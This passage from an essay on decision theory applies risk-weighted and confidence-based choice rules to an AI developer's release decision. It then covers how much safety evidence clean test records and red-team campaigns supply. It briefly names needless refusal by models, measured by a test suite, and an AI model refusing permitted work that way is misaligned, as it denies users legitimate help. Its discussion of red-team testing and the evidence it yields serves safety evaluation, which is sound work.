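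An expected-utility maximiser can also make Allais's choices if the outcomes include feelings such as regret. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing in a lottery that nearly always pays nothing, which would make the two $0 results different outcomes. This is plausible for a person who will feel the regret, but less so for the public consequences of an AI release. And if a theorist could redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looked inconsistent, expected utility theory would not rule out any pattern of choices.

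Violating the principle could also have strange results for a developer. Suppose that full release and withholding are the only options, and that a regulator will block half of all applications at random. If the regulator blocks the application, the developer releases nothing and gets 0. With r(q) = q², applying for full release scores

−10,000 + 0.9998² × 10,000 + 0.4998² × 10 = −1.50,

so the developer doesn't apply. Yet if the developer already had permission, full release would score 1.99 and the developer would go ahead. A defender of Buchak's theory can say that the application is a different gamble, because the benefit is no longer almost certain. But the regulator's random choice reveals nothing about the system, and it is hard to see why it should make a release unacceptable that the developer would carry out once approved.

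### Repeated gambles

Another argument for expected utility is that people who follow it do better in the long run. For example, with the risk function r(q) = q², a coin toss that wins 200 units of utility or loses 100 scores −25, so a person with this function would refuse it. A package of three independent tosses scores about 9, because wins and losses partly cancel out, so the same person would accept it. But if they considered the tosses one at a time, they would refuse all three.

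A risk-averse person can avoid this by judging the whole series together, so the argument supports taking a broader view of one's choices as much as it supports expected utility. The argument is also weak for rare disasters. Suppose a developer could survive any number of disasters and every release carried the same independent risk of 0.0004. With r(q) = q², a policy of full release would score higher than one of limited release only once the series reached about 65,000 releases, which is more powerful systems than any developer will release.

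### Taking risks on behalf of others

Most of the people an AI disaster would harm have no part in the release decision. If reasonable people can differ in their attitudes to risk, the developer's own attitude may be the wrong one to use.

Buchak argues that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should use the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable, because nobody should have to bear a risk they could reasonably reject. Buchak contrasts this with choosing ice cream for an acquaintance, where it is reasonable to pick chocolate because most people prefer it. The fact that most people would take a risk is not a good enough reason to impose it if a sizable minority would refuse. Buchak applies the idea to climate policy, where the people most affected have yet to be born and nobody knows their attitudes to risk.

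Pettigrew supports a weaker version of Buchak's view. Suppose eight climbers are roped together and the leader cannot consult the others before a dangerous stretch. They agree about the value of the summit, how bad an injury would be and the chance of a fall, but three would turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to the more cautious members of a group. But Pettigrew rejects Buchak's default to the most cautious reasonable attitude. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse a risk, that person could hardly complain that others had taken it on their behalf. Likewise, a government may build nuclear power stations even though some citizens reasonably think the dangers outweigh the benefits.

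Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that the climbers' attitudes to risk explain the case. They think it more natural to say that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general. Consent matters for AI because people can agree to use a system but usually cannot refuse the risks created by other people's use.

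If attitudes to risk matter, there are two ways to take a group's attitudes into account. The first is to add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply a shared risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew proposes. The second is to work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own risk function, and then combine the results. Mogensen shows that these methods can rank options differently, using an example of two people with Allais's preferences. One policy gives Afryea gamble A and Beom-seok gamble D, with the same ticket deciding both payouts. The other gives Afryea B and Beom-seok C. Both people prefer what they get under the second policy. But whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay the same amounts to different people, so the total is the same.

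Mogensen argues that anyone who wants to respect people's attitudes to risk should choose the second policy, because both people prefer it. Someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are has no reason to favour either policy. Pettigrew replies that a decision-maker has to justify the risk function to the people affected, but not every decision that results from it. Mogensen finds this unconvincing, because using two people's own risk function is a poor justification for ignoring what they both wanted.

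Respecting each person's attitude to risk becomes harder when a decision affects who will exist. Mogensen argues that a gamble has no risk-weighted value for a person who will never be born under some of its outcomes, because that person would have no level of welfare in those outcomes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a further problem, using the example of a prospective parent. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have made the other choice.

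These problems matter most for risks of extinction and for effects over many generations. If the main danger of a release is a large cyberattack next year, almost all of the victims would be people who are already alive, and a principle of respecting their attitudes can still apply.

### Whether risk aversion favours extinction

Risk weighting gives extra weight to the worst outcome, which may not be extinction. Pettigrew uses this to challenge *longtermists*, who think the most urgent priorities are those that improve humanity's long-run future. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

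| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can raise or lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction has the higher expected utility, because a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one. The expected gain is about a billion happy years of life.

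With r(q) = q^1.5, the donor should raise the probability of extinction instead. This function reduces the weight of the happy future from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million and increases the weight of the miserable one to 1.5 in 10 million, so avoiding the miserable future matters more than securing the happy one. The function is only moderately cautious. Someone who used it would value Sheila's even chance of 100 species as much as about 35 species for certain.

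Pettigrew does not recommend trying to bring about extinction and is unsure what to conclude. One could reject risk weighting or the assumption that value is simply total pleasure minus total pain. For example, the ranking would reverse if a long happy future had enough extra value from art and science.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that someone who fears a miserable future should work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarian rule. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a happy or mediocre future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. War, or a reckless race to build advanced AI, might leave survivors in the misery the donor wanted to prevent. Their reply is a strong objection to the practical recommendation,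 but it doesn't refute the theoretical conclusion that a painless extinction could be better than the status quo.

They also describe a case where risk weighting makes a useful ability look harmful. Civilisations on Earth and another planet will either both become utopias, with probability 0.7, or both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. Humanity can end its own civilisation now, or first wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it end the other planet's civilisation as well. With r(q) = q², ending only Earth's civilisation now scores −2, while waiting scores −15.5. Leaving both planets empty would score 0, so the technology would let humanity avoid an unacceptable gamble. But the chance of getting it adds a middle outcome that takes weight away from the utopia, which lowers the plan's score.

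### Risk attitudes for AI agents

After release, an AI agent may itself take risks for its users. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of two people, Nate and Kate, who agree about how much they like two restaurants and how likely they are to get a table at each. Nate would try the popular restaurant, where the chance of a table is 50%, and Kate would book the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only these shared values and probabilities could not make the right choice for both.

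Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two possible designs. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude that the developer chooses or keeps within narrow limits. Copying a user's attitude accurately requires good evidence about it, but Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices between lotteries predict real choices poorly and that different ways of asking can give inconsistent answers.

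An agent that copies a reckless user may also harm other people and leave it unclear who is responsible. Developers therefore have moral, legal and reputational reasons to consider limiting the risks their agents can take. Such limits seem easiest to justify when the harm would fall on other people, because users have no right to let their agents risk a stranger's savings, even if they are free to risk their own.

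## Rules that demand more confidence when more is at stake

Under the rules described so far, multiplying every utility in the release example by 1,000 does not change the developer's choice. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) develops a theory under which the choice can change. The theory formalizes the maxim that higher-stakes decisions require more confidence in the beliefs that guide them.

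### One estimate and two projects

Hill imagines a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Meteorologists disagree about how likely the fumes are to reach the fields, but the governor thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their opinions fairly well, and approves the factory. The project falls through, and the governor is then asked to allow genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen is exactly as likely to reach the neighbouring fields as the fumes were, because both depend on the weather, but the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times larger. Approval would again maximise expected utility under the same estimate, but the governor no longer feels sure enough of the estimate to rely on it.

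Hill puts numbers on this with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue and the rest are red. Advisers, who have not counted them, estimate that at most ten are red. A small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red, and a large bet multiplies both amounts by 1,000. Utility is proportional to money. If the governor trusts the advisers, the small bet is worth at least

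0.99999 × $10,000 − 0.00001 × $1,000,000 = $9,989.90,

so the governor accepts it. For the large bet, the governor relies only on what is certain, which is that red has a probability of at most 0.01. The lowest expected value is then

0.99 × $10 million − 0.01 × $1,000 million = −$100,000,

and the governor refuses. Γ-maximin with one fixed credal set cannot produce both choices. If the set extends to 0.01, the small bet scores −$100, and if it stops at 0.00001, the large bet scores nearly $10 million.

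### From the stakes to a set of probabilities

Hill represents a person's beliefs by a *confidence ranking*, a series of credal sets, each contained in the next. Each set corresponds to a *confidence level*, with wider sets for higher levels. A person holds a judgement at a given level if it is true under every probability in that level's set, so the person holds fewer judgements at higher levels. Suppose an engineer's data on a reactor part give a 95% confidence interval of 0.0002 to 0.0005 for its probability of failure, and a 99% interval of 0.00005 to 0.00065. The engineer can be more confident that the probability is below 0.00065, which is true throughout both intervals, than that it is above 0.0002, which is true only throughout the narrower one.

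The theory also needs a measure of the stakes. In the version that Hill studies most closely, the stakes of an option depend on its worst possible outcome. A function called the *cautiousness coefficient* then gives the confidence level that these stakes require, and higher stakes never require a lower level. Finally, the person applies one of the rules for credal sets to the set at that level. With Γ-maximin,

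score of *a* = min EU(*a*, *p*), for *p* in D(stakes of *a*),

where D is the cautiousness coefficient. The engineer might use a 99.9% interval when choosing technology for a nuclear plant, and a 95% interval from the same data for a smelting plant.

Suppose the developer in the release example has four confidence levels. For each level, the table gives the lowest expected utility of full release and of limited release, the choice under Γ-maximin, and the options that maximality permits.

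| Level | Probability of danger | Full release | Limited release | Γ-maximin | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 5.996 | 5.598 | full | full |
| 2 | 0.0002 to 0.001 | −0.010 | 4.994 | limited | full or limited |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.004 | −30.040 | 1.976 | limited | full or limited |
| 4 | 0.00005 to 0.01 | −90.100 | −4.060 | withhold | any of the three |

Suppose also that the developer picks the level based on the worst outcome of any available option. A possible loss of up to 10 requires level 1, up to 1,000 requires level 2, up to 100,000 requires level 3, and anything larger requires level 4. The worst outcome in the original example is −10,000, so the developer uses level 3 and chooses limited release.

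If the developer divides every utility by 1,000, the worst outcome is −10, so level 1 is enough. The developer then chooses full release, which scores 0.005996 against 0.005598 for the next-best option. If the developer instead multiplies the original utilities by 1,000, the possible loss is 10 million, so level 4 is required and the developer withholds the system. A developer who maximised expected utility using the best estimate of 0.0004 would choose full release at all three scales.

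### The axioms in words

Hill proves that a person follows the Γ-maximin version of the theory exactly when their preferences satisfy six axioms. Three are standard: the person ranks all options consistently, the ranking does not jump when options change slightly, and the person is not indifferent among all options. Two others are familiar principles that Hill applies only to comparisons at equal stakes. An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

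The remaining axiom, which contains the new idea, concerns changes in the stakes. A person who prefers a gamble to a sure amount must still prefer the gamble when the stakes fall, and a person who prefers the sure amount must still prefer it when the stakes rise. Suppose someone can either lose $250 for certain or take a gamble that loses $1,000 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. Anyone who takes this gamble must also take the same gamble at one-twentieth the size, risking a $50 loss to avoid a sure loss of $12.50. But a person who pays the $250 may still take the $50 gamble, a combination that ordinary Γ-maximin forbids.

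Under Hill's optional seventh axiom, the person obeys the usual independence principle when the stakes are low enough. The smallest set then contains a single probability, as level 1 does here, so the person maximises expected utility in minor decisions.

People who follow the theory can't accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Every bet they accept has an expected value of at least zero under the probabilities in the smallest set, so the total does too. They can still miss a certain gain. Elga's two bets involve at most $15, which may be little enough for a single probability to apply, in which case the person takes at least one of them. With millions at stake, the same person might refuse both and miss the gain.

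### Fixed beliefs and variable reliance

Hill argues that the governor's beliefs stay fixed even when the governor uses different probabilities for different decisions. The confidence ranking is the same for both projects, and the stakes change only which beliefs the governor is willing to rely on. Similarly, an investor can put money into a new vaccine but refuse to let a daughter take it without having two opinions about whether it works. Hill compares relying on different beliefs for different decisions to choosing a hammer for a bookcase and a wrecking ball for a building.

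Someone who maximises expected utility could object that the theory counts a large loss twice, first in the utilities and again when it widens the credal set. Hill can reply that the utility measures how bad the outcome would be, while the cautiousness coefficient measures how willing someone is to act on poorly supported judgements. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks the weight of evidence should not affect the choice.

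A clearer advantage is that the theory separates beliefs from caution. Suppose Ann and Bob both use Γ-maximin to bet on an urn of unknown composition. Ann's credal set for drawing black runs from 0 to 1, and Bob's from 0.25 to 0.75. We can't tell from these sets alone whether Bob knows more about the urn or is just bolder. In Hill's theory, if they have the same confidence ranking but different cautiousness coefficients, they differ only in caution. Hill therefore proposes that experts supply the ranking and policy-makers set the coefficient.

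This would ease the difficulty that Rudner's argument raised for reporting a range, because an assessor could report all four ranges in the table and let the decision-maker choose among them.

### When confident beliefs do not settle the choice

*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) combines the confidence ranking with a rule close to maximality. A person prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set that the stakes require. At high stakes, this often leaves them with no preference, so Hill weakens the usual axioms to allow for that. A person who prefers A to B and B to C may have no preference between A and C when that comparison involves higher stakes, but they cannot prefer C to A. Anyone who can choose between two options at high stakes must also be able to choose between them at lower stakes.

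At level 4 the developer has no preference among the three options. Hill describes two strategies for a developer that cannot postpone the decision. The first is to *respect confidence*, which means keeping to the level 4 set and applying a more decisive rule. If that rule is Γ-maximin, the developer withholds the system. The second is to *go on hunches*, which means using every belief the developer has, however weak. In this case the developer relies on 0.0004 and chooses full release.

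In Hill's examples, an entrepreneur or a general in battle goes on hunches, while a doctor or a governor considering a nuclear plant respects confidence. Going on hunches is hard to justify for a risky release, because the developer would demand the most confidence when the stakes were highest and then, finding it did not have enough, act on the belief it was least sure of.

Respecting confidence can also cause trouble if the stakes depend on which two options the person is comparing. Hill describes a case with two states, where the best estimate of the first state's probability is 0.6.

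| Option | First state | Second state | Value at 0.6 | Lowest value from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| B | 4,100 | −2,000 | 1,660 | 440 |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 400 |

Comparisons with B involve a possible loss of 2,000, so the person must use the wider range and prefers A to B and B to C. Comparing A with C involves no possible loss, so the person uses 0.6 and prefers C to A, which makes the preferences circular. Hill shows that a person can avoid this by setting each option's stakes independently of the alternatives. C then scores 600, A scores 500 and B scores 440.

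### Earlier theories and the smooth ambiguity model

In 1982 the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed ranking probability distributions by their "epistemic reliability", roughly how well a person's knowledge supports them. The person discards the unreliable distributions and applies Γ-maximin to the rest. According to Hill, Gärdenfors and Sahlin had no formal account of how the required reliability depends on the decision.

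Nau (1989), in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, noted that they also declined to explain how to measure reliability. Nau tied confidence to the size of the bets a person will accept. Suppose someone has $100 to bet with and gives an event a lower probability of 0.65 with a confidence weight of 0.5, 0.6 with a weight of 0.8, and 0.55 with a weight of 1. They will pay 65 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they risk at most $50, 60 cents if they risk at most $80, and 55 cents even if they risk all $100. This makes confidence measurable, but it combines how sure the person is with how cautious they are, and Hill keeps these separate.

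The *smooth ambiguity model*, which the economist Peter Klibanoff and colleagues proposed in 2005, attaches a weight μ(*p*) to each possible probability and scores an option by

Σ μ(*p*) × φ(EU(*a*, *p*)).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, the person dislikes options whose expected utility depends heavily on which probability is right.

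The smooth model can also make someone more cautious as the stakes grow. The earlier developer was 90% sure of a theory that rules out danger, and put the probability of danger at 0.004 if that theory is false. With φ(*x*) = −e^(−*x*/10), full release is as good as a guaranteed utility of about −8.5 and limited release is as good as one of about 5.5, so the developer chooses limited release. If every utility is a thousand times smaller, φ is nearly straight over the relevant range, and the developer chooses full release.

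Hill proves that no ambiguity-averse version of the model fits a governor who accepts the small bet but ignores the advisers entirely whenever the possible loss exceeds $10 million. This objection matters less if the governor's caution increases gradually. A more serious problem is that anyone with such precise weights can multiply them out. In the example, 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0004, and it is unclear why a developer who can calculate this number should not use it.

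The economist Massimo Marinacci defends the model on the grounds that people may reasonably have different attitudes to randomness in the world and ignorance about which theory is right. Hill responds with three reports that contain the same probabilities. In the first, experts are sure of the probabilities and the process is random. In the second, they are equally sure, but the probabilities reflect ignorance of how the process works. In the third, the probabilities again reflect ignorance, but the experts have little faith in them and give them only under pressure. The model lets a policy-maker treat the first two reports differently, although the experts are equally confident in both, yet it requires the same decision for the last two, where their confidence differs.

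Hill's theory also needs less information from experts, who only have to say which judgements they are more confident in, not how much more. It requires more than a single interval, but it keeps the best estimate, which critics of maximality complained of losing.

### Putting confidence on a common scale

Two experts who both report "high confidence" may mean different things. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, proposes comparing their confidence using an urn of 20 balls, each red or blue, in unknown proportion. Someone watches an even number of draws with replacement, and exactly half are red. The judgement that the next ball has at least a 0.4 chance of being red deserves more confidence after 100 draws than after 10. An assessor could therefore report that they are as confident that the probability of danger is below 0.004 as they would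 be in the urn judgement after 100 draws.

This gives the experts a shared vocabulary, but it is hard to apply. Evidence about an AI system includes test results, experience with other models and arguments about safeguards, and nobody has a standard way to convert these into a number of draws. An assessor who fears a disaster might choose a low number for that reason, which would bring their values back into the report.

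The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already reports confidence separately from probability. It uses five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", depending on the evidence and how far experts agree. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) applies the theory to the panel's statements about how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The panel has high confidence that the warming is "likely" to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. It has only medium confidence that the warming is "very likely", meaning at least 90%, to be below 5°C. A policy-maker who needs only medium confidence can therefore put the chance of more than 5°C at no more than 10%, while one who needs high confidence has to allow for a chance of up to 34%.

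A report on an AI system could take the same form, putting the probability of danger below 0.001 with medium confidence and below 0.004 with high confidence. Hill recommends reporting at several confidence levels and letting policy-makers say which ones they need.

The philosophers Joe Roussos, Richard Bradley and Roman Frigg have adapted the approach to insurance pricing, using estimates from a collection of hurricane models. Suppose an insurer's three most trusted models put the yearly chance that a hurricane destroys a building at 0.8% to 1.2%, while two less trusted models put it at 1.8% and 2.5%. For one building worth $1 million, the insurer might rely on the first three and charge at least $12,000. For a $1 billion group of buildings that one storm could destroy, it might use all five and charge at least $25 million, about twice as much per dollar insured.

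Confidence could also help experts combine their opinions. In one of Hill's examples, Laura gives a 0.9 probability that a rise in interest rates will have little effect on the labour market and 0.1 that it will have little effect on property. Ray gives the reverse, and each gives 0.09 that it will have little effect on both. Averaging their joint probabilities keeps the 0.09, although they reached it for opposite reasons. Hill suggests that people should compromise more readily on beliefs they are less sure of. If Laura is an expert on labour and Ray on property, the group might settle on 0.9 for each market, which makes the joint probability 0.81 if the two are independent.

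### Who measures the stakes

Hill allows many measures of the stakes besides an option's own worst outcome, including the gap between its best and worst outcomes and the worst outcome of any option on offer. The choice of measure can decide whether the developer releases the system. If the utilities in the original example were 100 times larger, full release could lose 1,000,000 and limited release 100,000. If the worst outcome of any option sets the stakes, level 4 applies to every option, limited release scores −406, and the developer withholds the system. If each option's own worst outcome sets its stakes, limited release needs only level 3 and scores 197.6, so the developer chooses it.

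Using the worst outcome on offer also has the odd consequence that adding an option can change the developer's choice even if that option is never the best one. Suppose the developer in the original example could also let anyone download the system, which is worth 11 if the system is safe and −1,000,000 if it is dangerous. This is not the best option at any probability in the table, but adding it raises the required level from 3 to 4, so the developer withholds the system instead of choosing limited release. Giving each option its own stakes prevents this, but then the developer judges full release by the probability range at level 3 and limited release by the narrower range at level 2, although the system is equally likely to be dangerous either way.

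Someone must also choose how much confidence to require at each level of stakes. If the developer required level 4 for any possible loss above 5,000, rather than above 100,000, it would withhold the system in the original example. Hill regards this choice as a value judgement, like the choice of utilities. That seems right, but people get little practice in judging how much confidence a catastrophic risk requires. A developer that could set the levels after seeing the results could justify almost any release, so someone else should set them beforehand.

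### A thousand small rollouts

Suppose the developer divides the full release into 1,000 rollouts, each to a different thousandth of the users, and that gains and losses are proportional to the number of users. Each rollout is worth 0.01 if the system is safe and −10 if it is dangerous. Judged separately, each requires only level 1, so the developer approves them all. Because they involve the same system, the rollouts are either all safe or all dangerous, and their total is worth 10 or −10,000. The developer has made a full release that it would have rejected as a single decision.

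Hill considers a person who would pay $10 to add a particular bet to their portfolio, whatever it already contains. Ordinary transitivity, applied repeatedly, implies that they should also want to spend $10,000 on 1,000 such bets. Under Hill's weaker axiom, they can have no preference about the larger purchase. The developer can therefore accept one rollout and reject the whole series without contradiction, but the axiom doesn't determine where it should stop.

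Hill presents small steps as useful in economic reform, because people who resist a large reform when they are unsure of its effects may accept smaller reforms in the same direction. For a dangerous AI system, the same process would let a developer reach an unacceptable total risk through a series of acceptable steps.

Nau drops the assumption that any combination of acceptable bets is acceptable. Someone who will risk half their money at a given price therefore need not take a second bet of the same size at that price. A developer could likewise judge each rollout by the total possible loss from all rollouts so far. The first full rollout would need only level 1. A second would raise the possible loss to 20 and require level 2, where limited access is better. The developer would then give full access to one group and limited access to the other 999.

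Someone still has to decide which rollouts to count together. A developer could call its next update a new product, and ten companies could each make a release small enough to pass alone. Counting too much together is also a mistake. Almost any decision is part of something larger, so a developer that added up everything would need level 4 to fix a minor bug. Expected utility avoids the problem because of the same scale invariance that Hill rejects. At a probability of 0.0004, full release beats limited release whether the developer decides once or a thousand times.

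## How much safety evidence testing can supply

A developer that demands more evidence for a riskier release must get most of it from tests, and rare failures take many tests to rule out. Suppose a system goes through *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is *q* per trial, the probability of this clean record is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

The upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is the value of *q* that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

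*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6.9/*n* at 99.9% confidence. After 3,000 such trials, the developer can put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, or below 0.23% with 99.9% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above 0.1% would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the trials. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which would also depend on the developer's prior beliefs.

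| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | For 99.9% | For 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 69,075 | 138,149 |

If the trials really are independent, ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many of them, but going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence at the same rate takes fewer than five times as many.

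Even a low failure rate can mean many failures when a system is widely used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate per query. A system that passed 3,000 trials without failing could still fail about 1,000 times in a million queries. That many failures may be acceptable if they are rude answers, but not if they are working plans for an attack.

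### How the interval narrows

The *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which Walley proposed in 1996, turns a test record into lower and upper probabilities. Each prior in its credal set has the weight of *s* imaginary trials, and the priors differ in how many of those trials failed, from none to all. After *k* failures in *n* real trials, the probability that the next trial fails runs

from *k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

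After *n* tests without a failure, the lower probability of failure is 0 and the upper probability is *s*/(*n* + *s*). The interval runs from 0 to 1 before any tests, but it avoids belief inertia and narrows as successful tests accumulate, because no prior has more weight than *s* trials.

The value of *s* sets how cautious the model is. Lowering the upper probability to 0.001 takes 999 clean trials if *s* is 1, 1,998 if *s* is 2, and 99,900 if *s* is 100, which was the weight of the imprecise players' priors in the coin simulations. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports that Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. With *s* at 2, the upper probability is about 2/*n*, which is no stricter than an 86% confidence bound. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with failures that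 disable several components at once, concludes that the model with *s* at 2 learns too fast when the record contains no failures. A developer worried about catastrophes has reason to choose a larger *s*, but the test record cannot determine how much larger.

Confidence bounds can also lead directly to a credal set. Martin, Prim and Williams (2026), in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, keep every probability distribution that gives the 95% confidence set a probability of at least 95%, the 99% set at least 99%, and so on for every level. They choose the action whose highest expected loss over these distributions is smallest, which is Γ-maximin in terms of losses. They prove that this method rarely makes an action look good when someone with partial knowledge of the truth would consider it poor. For the one-sided bounds above, the highest expected failure rate is 1/(*n*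 + 1), the same as in Walley's model with *s* = 1.

### Telling an unsafe model from a safer one

Kaur compares an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers at a rate *q*, with an acceptable one that gives them half as often, because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is

[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*/2)]^*n*.

If τ is the highest likelihood ratio that justifies release, the number of prompts must satisfy

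*n* ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*/2)].

As in the earlier decision threshold, τ is 1 divided by the product of the loss ratio and the prior odds. For even odds and a loss ratio of 100, τ is 0.01. The table shows the formula's exact result and the number of prompts, rounded up. It also includes a loss ratio of 1,000 for comparison.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Formula, loss ratio 100 | Prompts, loss ratio 100 | Prompts, loss ratio 1,000 |
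|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 914.1 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,203.4 | 9,204 | 13,806 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,096.5 | 92,097 | 138,145 |

A tenfold larger loss ratio requires only 50% more prompts, because the two harm rates stay fixed and the developer just has to be more certain which model it has. But if every use of a system brings a small benefit and a small chance of loss, a tenfold larger loss lowers the tolerable failure rate by about a factor of ten, so the number of trials needed rises tenfold.

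Kaur's standard is also very hard for an acceptable model to meet. A model that gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 200 has only about a 1% chance of giving none in 915 prompts. A usable test would have to allow a few harmful answers and compare the count with what acceptable and unacceptable models would produce.

A single harmful answer to 520 prompts can be evidence that a model is acceptable. An unsafe model with a 1% harm rate would give about five, and the acceptable model is nearly seven times as likely to give exactly one. This reasoning applies to how often a model causes harm, but one reproducible example is enough to show that a model can produce something dangerous.

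Kaur audited eight public evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without giving one, and seven of the suites are at least that large. For a harm rate of 0.1%, the same test takes 2,995 prompts, which none of the suites has. A model with that rate has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely cited suite of 520 harmful requests. Comparing models takes even more prompts. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each model, and the eight suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting it.

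These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on assumed harm rates, so they do not rank the suites by quality. For example, the XSTest suite uses safe prompts to measure how often a model refuses needlessly, so its results are not evidence about harmful answers, however many prompts it has.

### Better tests instead of more tests

The value of a test depends on how differently dangerous and safe systems respond to it. Kaur illustrates this with a red-team campaign in which experts adapt their attacks to the model's answers. Suppose a campaign would draw harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it draws none, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A fixed set of prompts needs about 4,400 clean answers to reach the same ratio when the unsafe model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000. Three independent campaigns that draw no harmful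 behaviour give a ratio of 1 in 729, which is enough to justify release if the prior odds are even and the loss ratio is 100.

If the same attack campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed attempts would be weaker evidence of safety than one failed attempt with the campaign that better separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Reports that give only the rate of successful attacks don't show how well a campaign separates the two. A saturated ability test is useless for ruling out danger for the same reason, since nearly every new model gets the top score.

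Kaur recommends running the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and reporting how often the procedure detects it. Developers routinely build such models, but almost none publish the detection rate. They also need to estimate how the procedure performs on acceptable models, which is harder. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has completed one trial. An independent second trial requires a different expert who starts again without any information from the first.

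### Worst-case priors

Engineers who assess the safety software of nuclear power plants also have to judge how likely rare failures are from records that show none. Some use *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe this as a special case of Γ-maximin with two options, accept and reject.

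An example in Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, has an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The requirement is at most one failure in 10,000. In the worst case, there is a 75% chance that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, and a 25% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. After *n* clean and independent demands, the odds that the system meets the requirement are

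3 × (0.99999/0.9999)^*n*.

The assessor reaches 99% confidence after about 38,800 demands and 99.9% after about 64,500.

The extra caution can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will all succeed. This assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. Another assessor accepts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst about how the probability is spread within each range. That assessor needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges. The first assessor's smaller number relies on details of the prior that may have had no evidence behind them.

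One failure raises the total number of demands needed to 9,229 for the first assessor and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 for the second. For some choices of ranges, no amount of later testing is enough. For instance, if the highest range starts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, then after a single failure the second assessor can never be more than about 95.5% sure that the next 46 demands will pass without failure.

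### When trials share a cause

All these calculations assume that one result does not affect the chance of the next, or at least that each trial adds new information. Evaluation suites often contain many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts to a group and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. Their 95% bound on the harm rate rises from about 0.6% to 2%.

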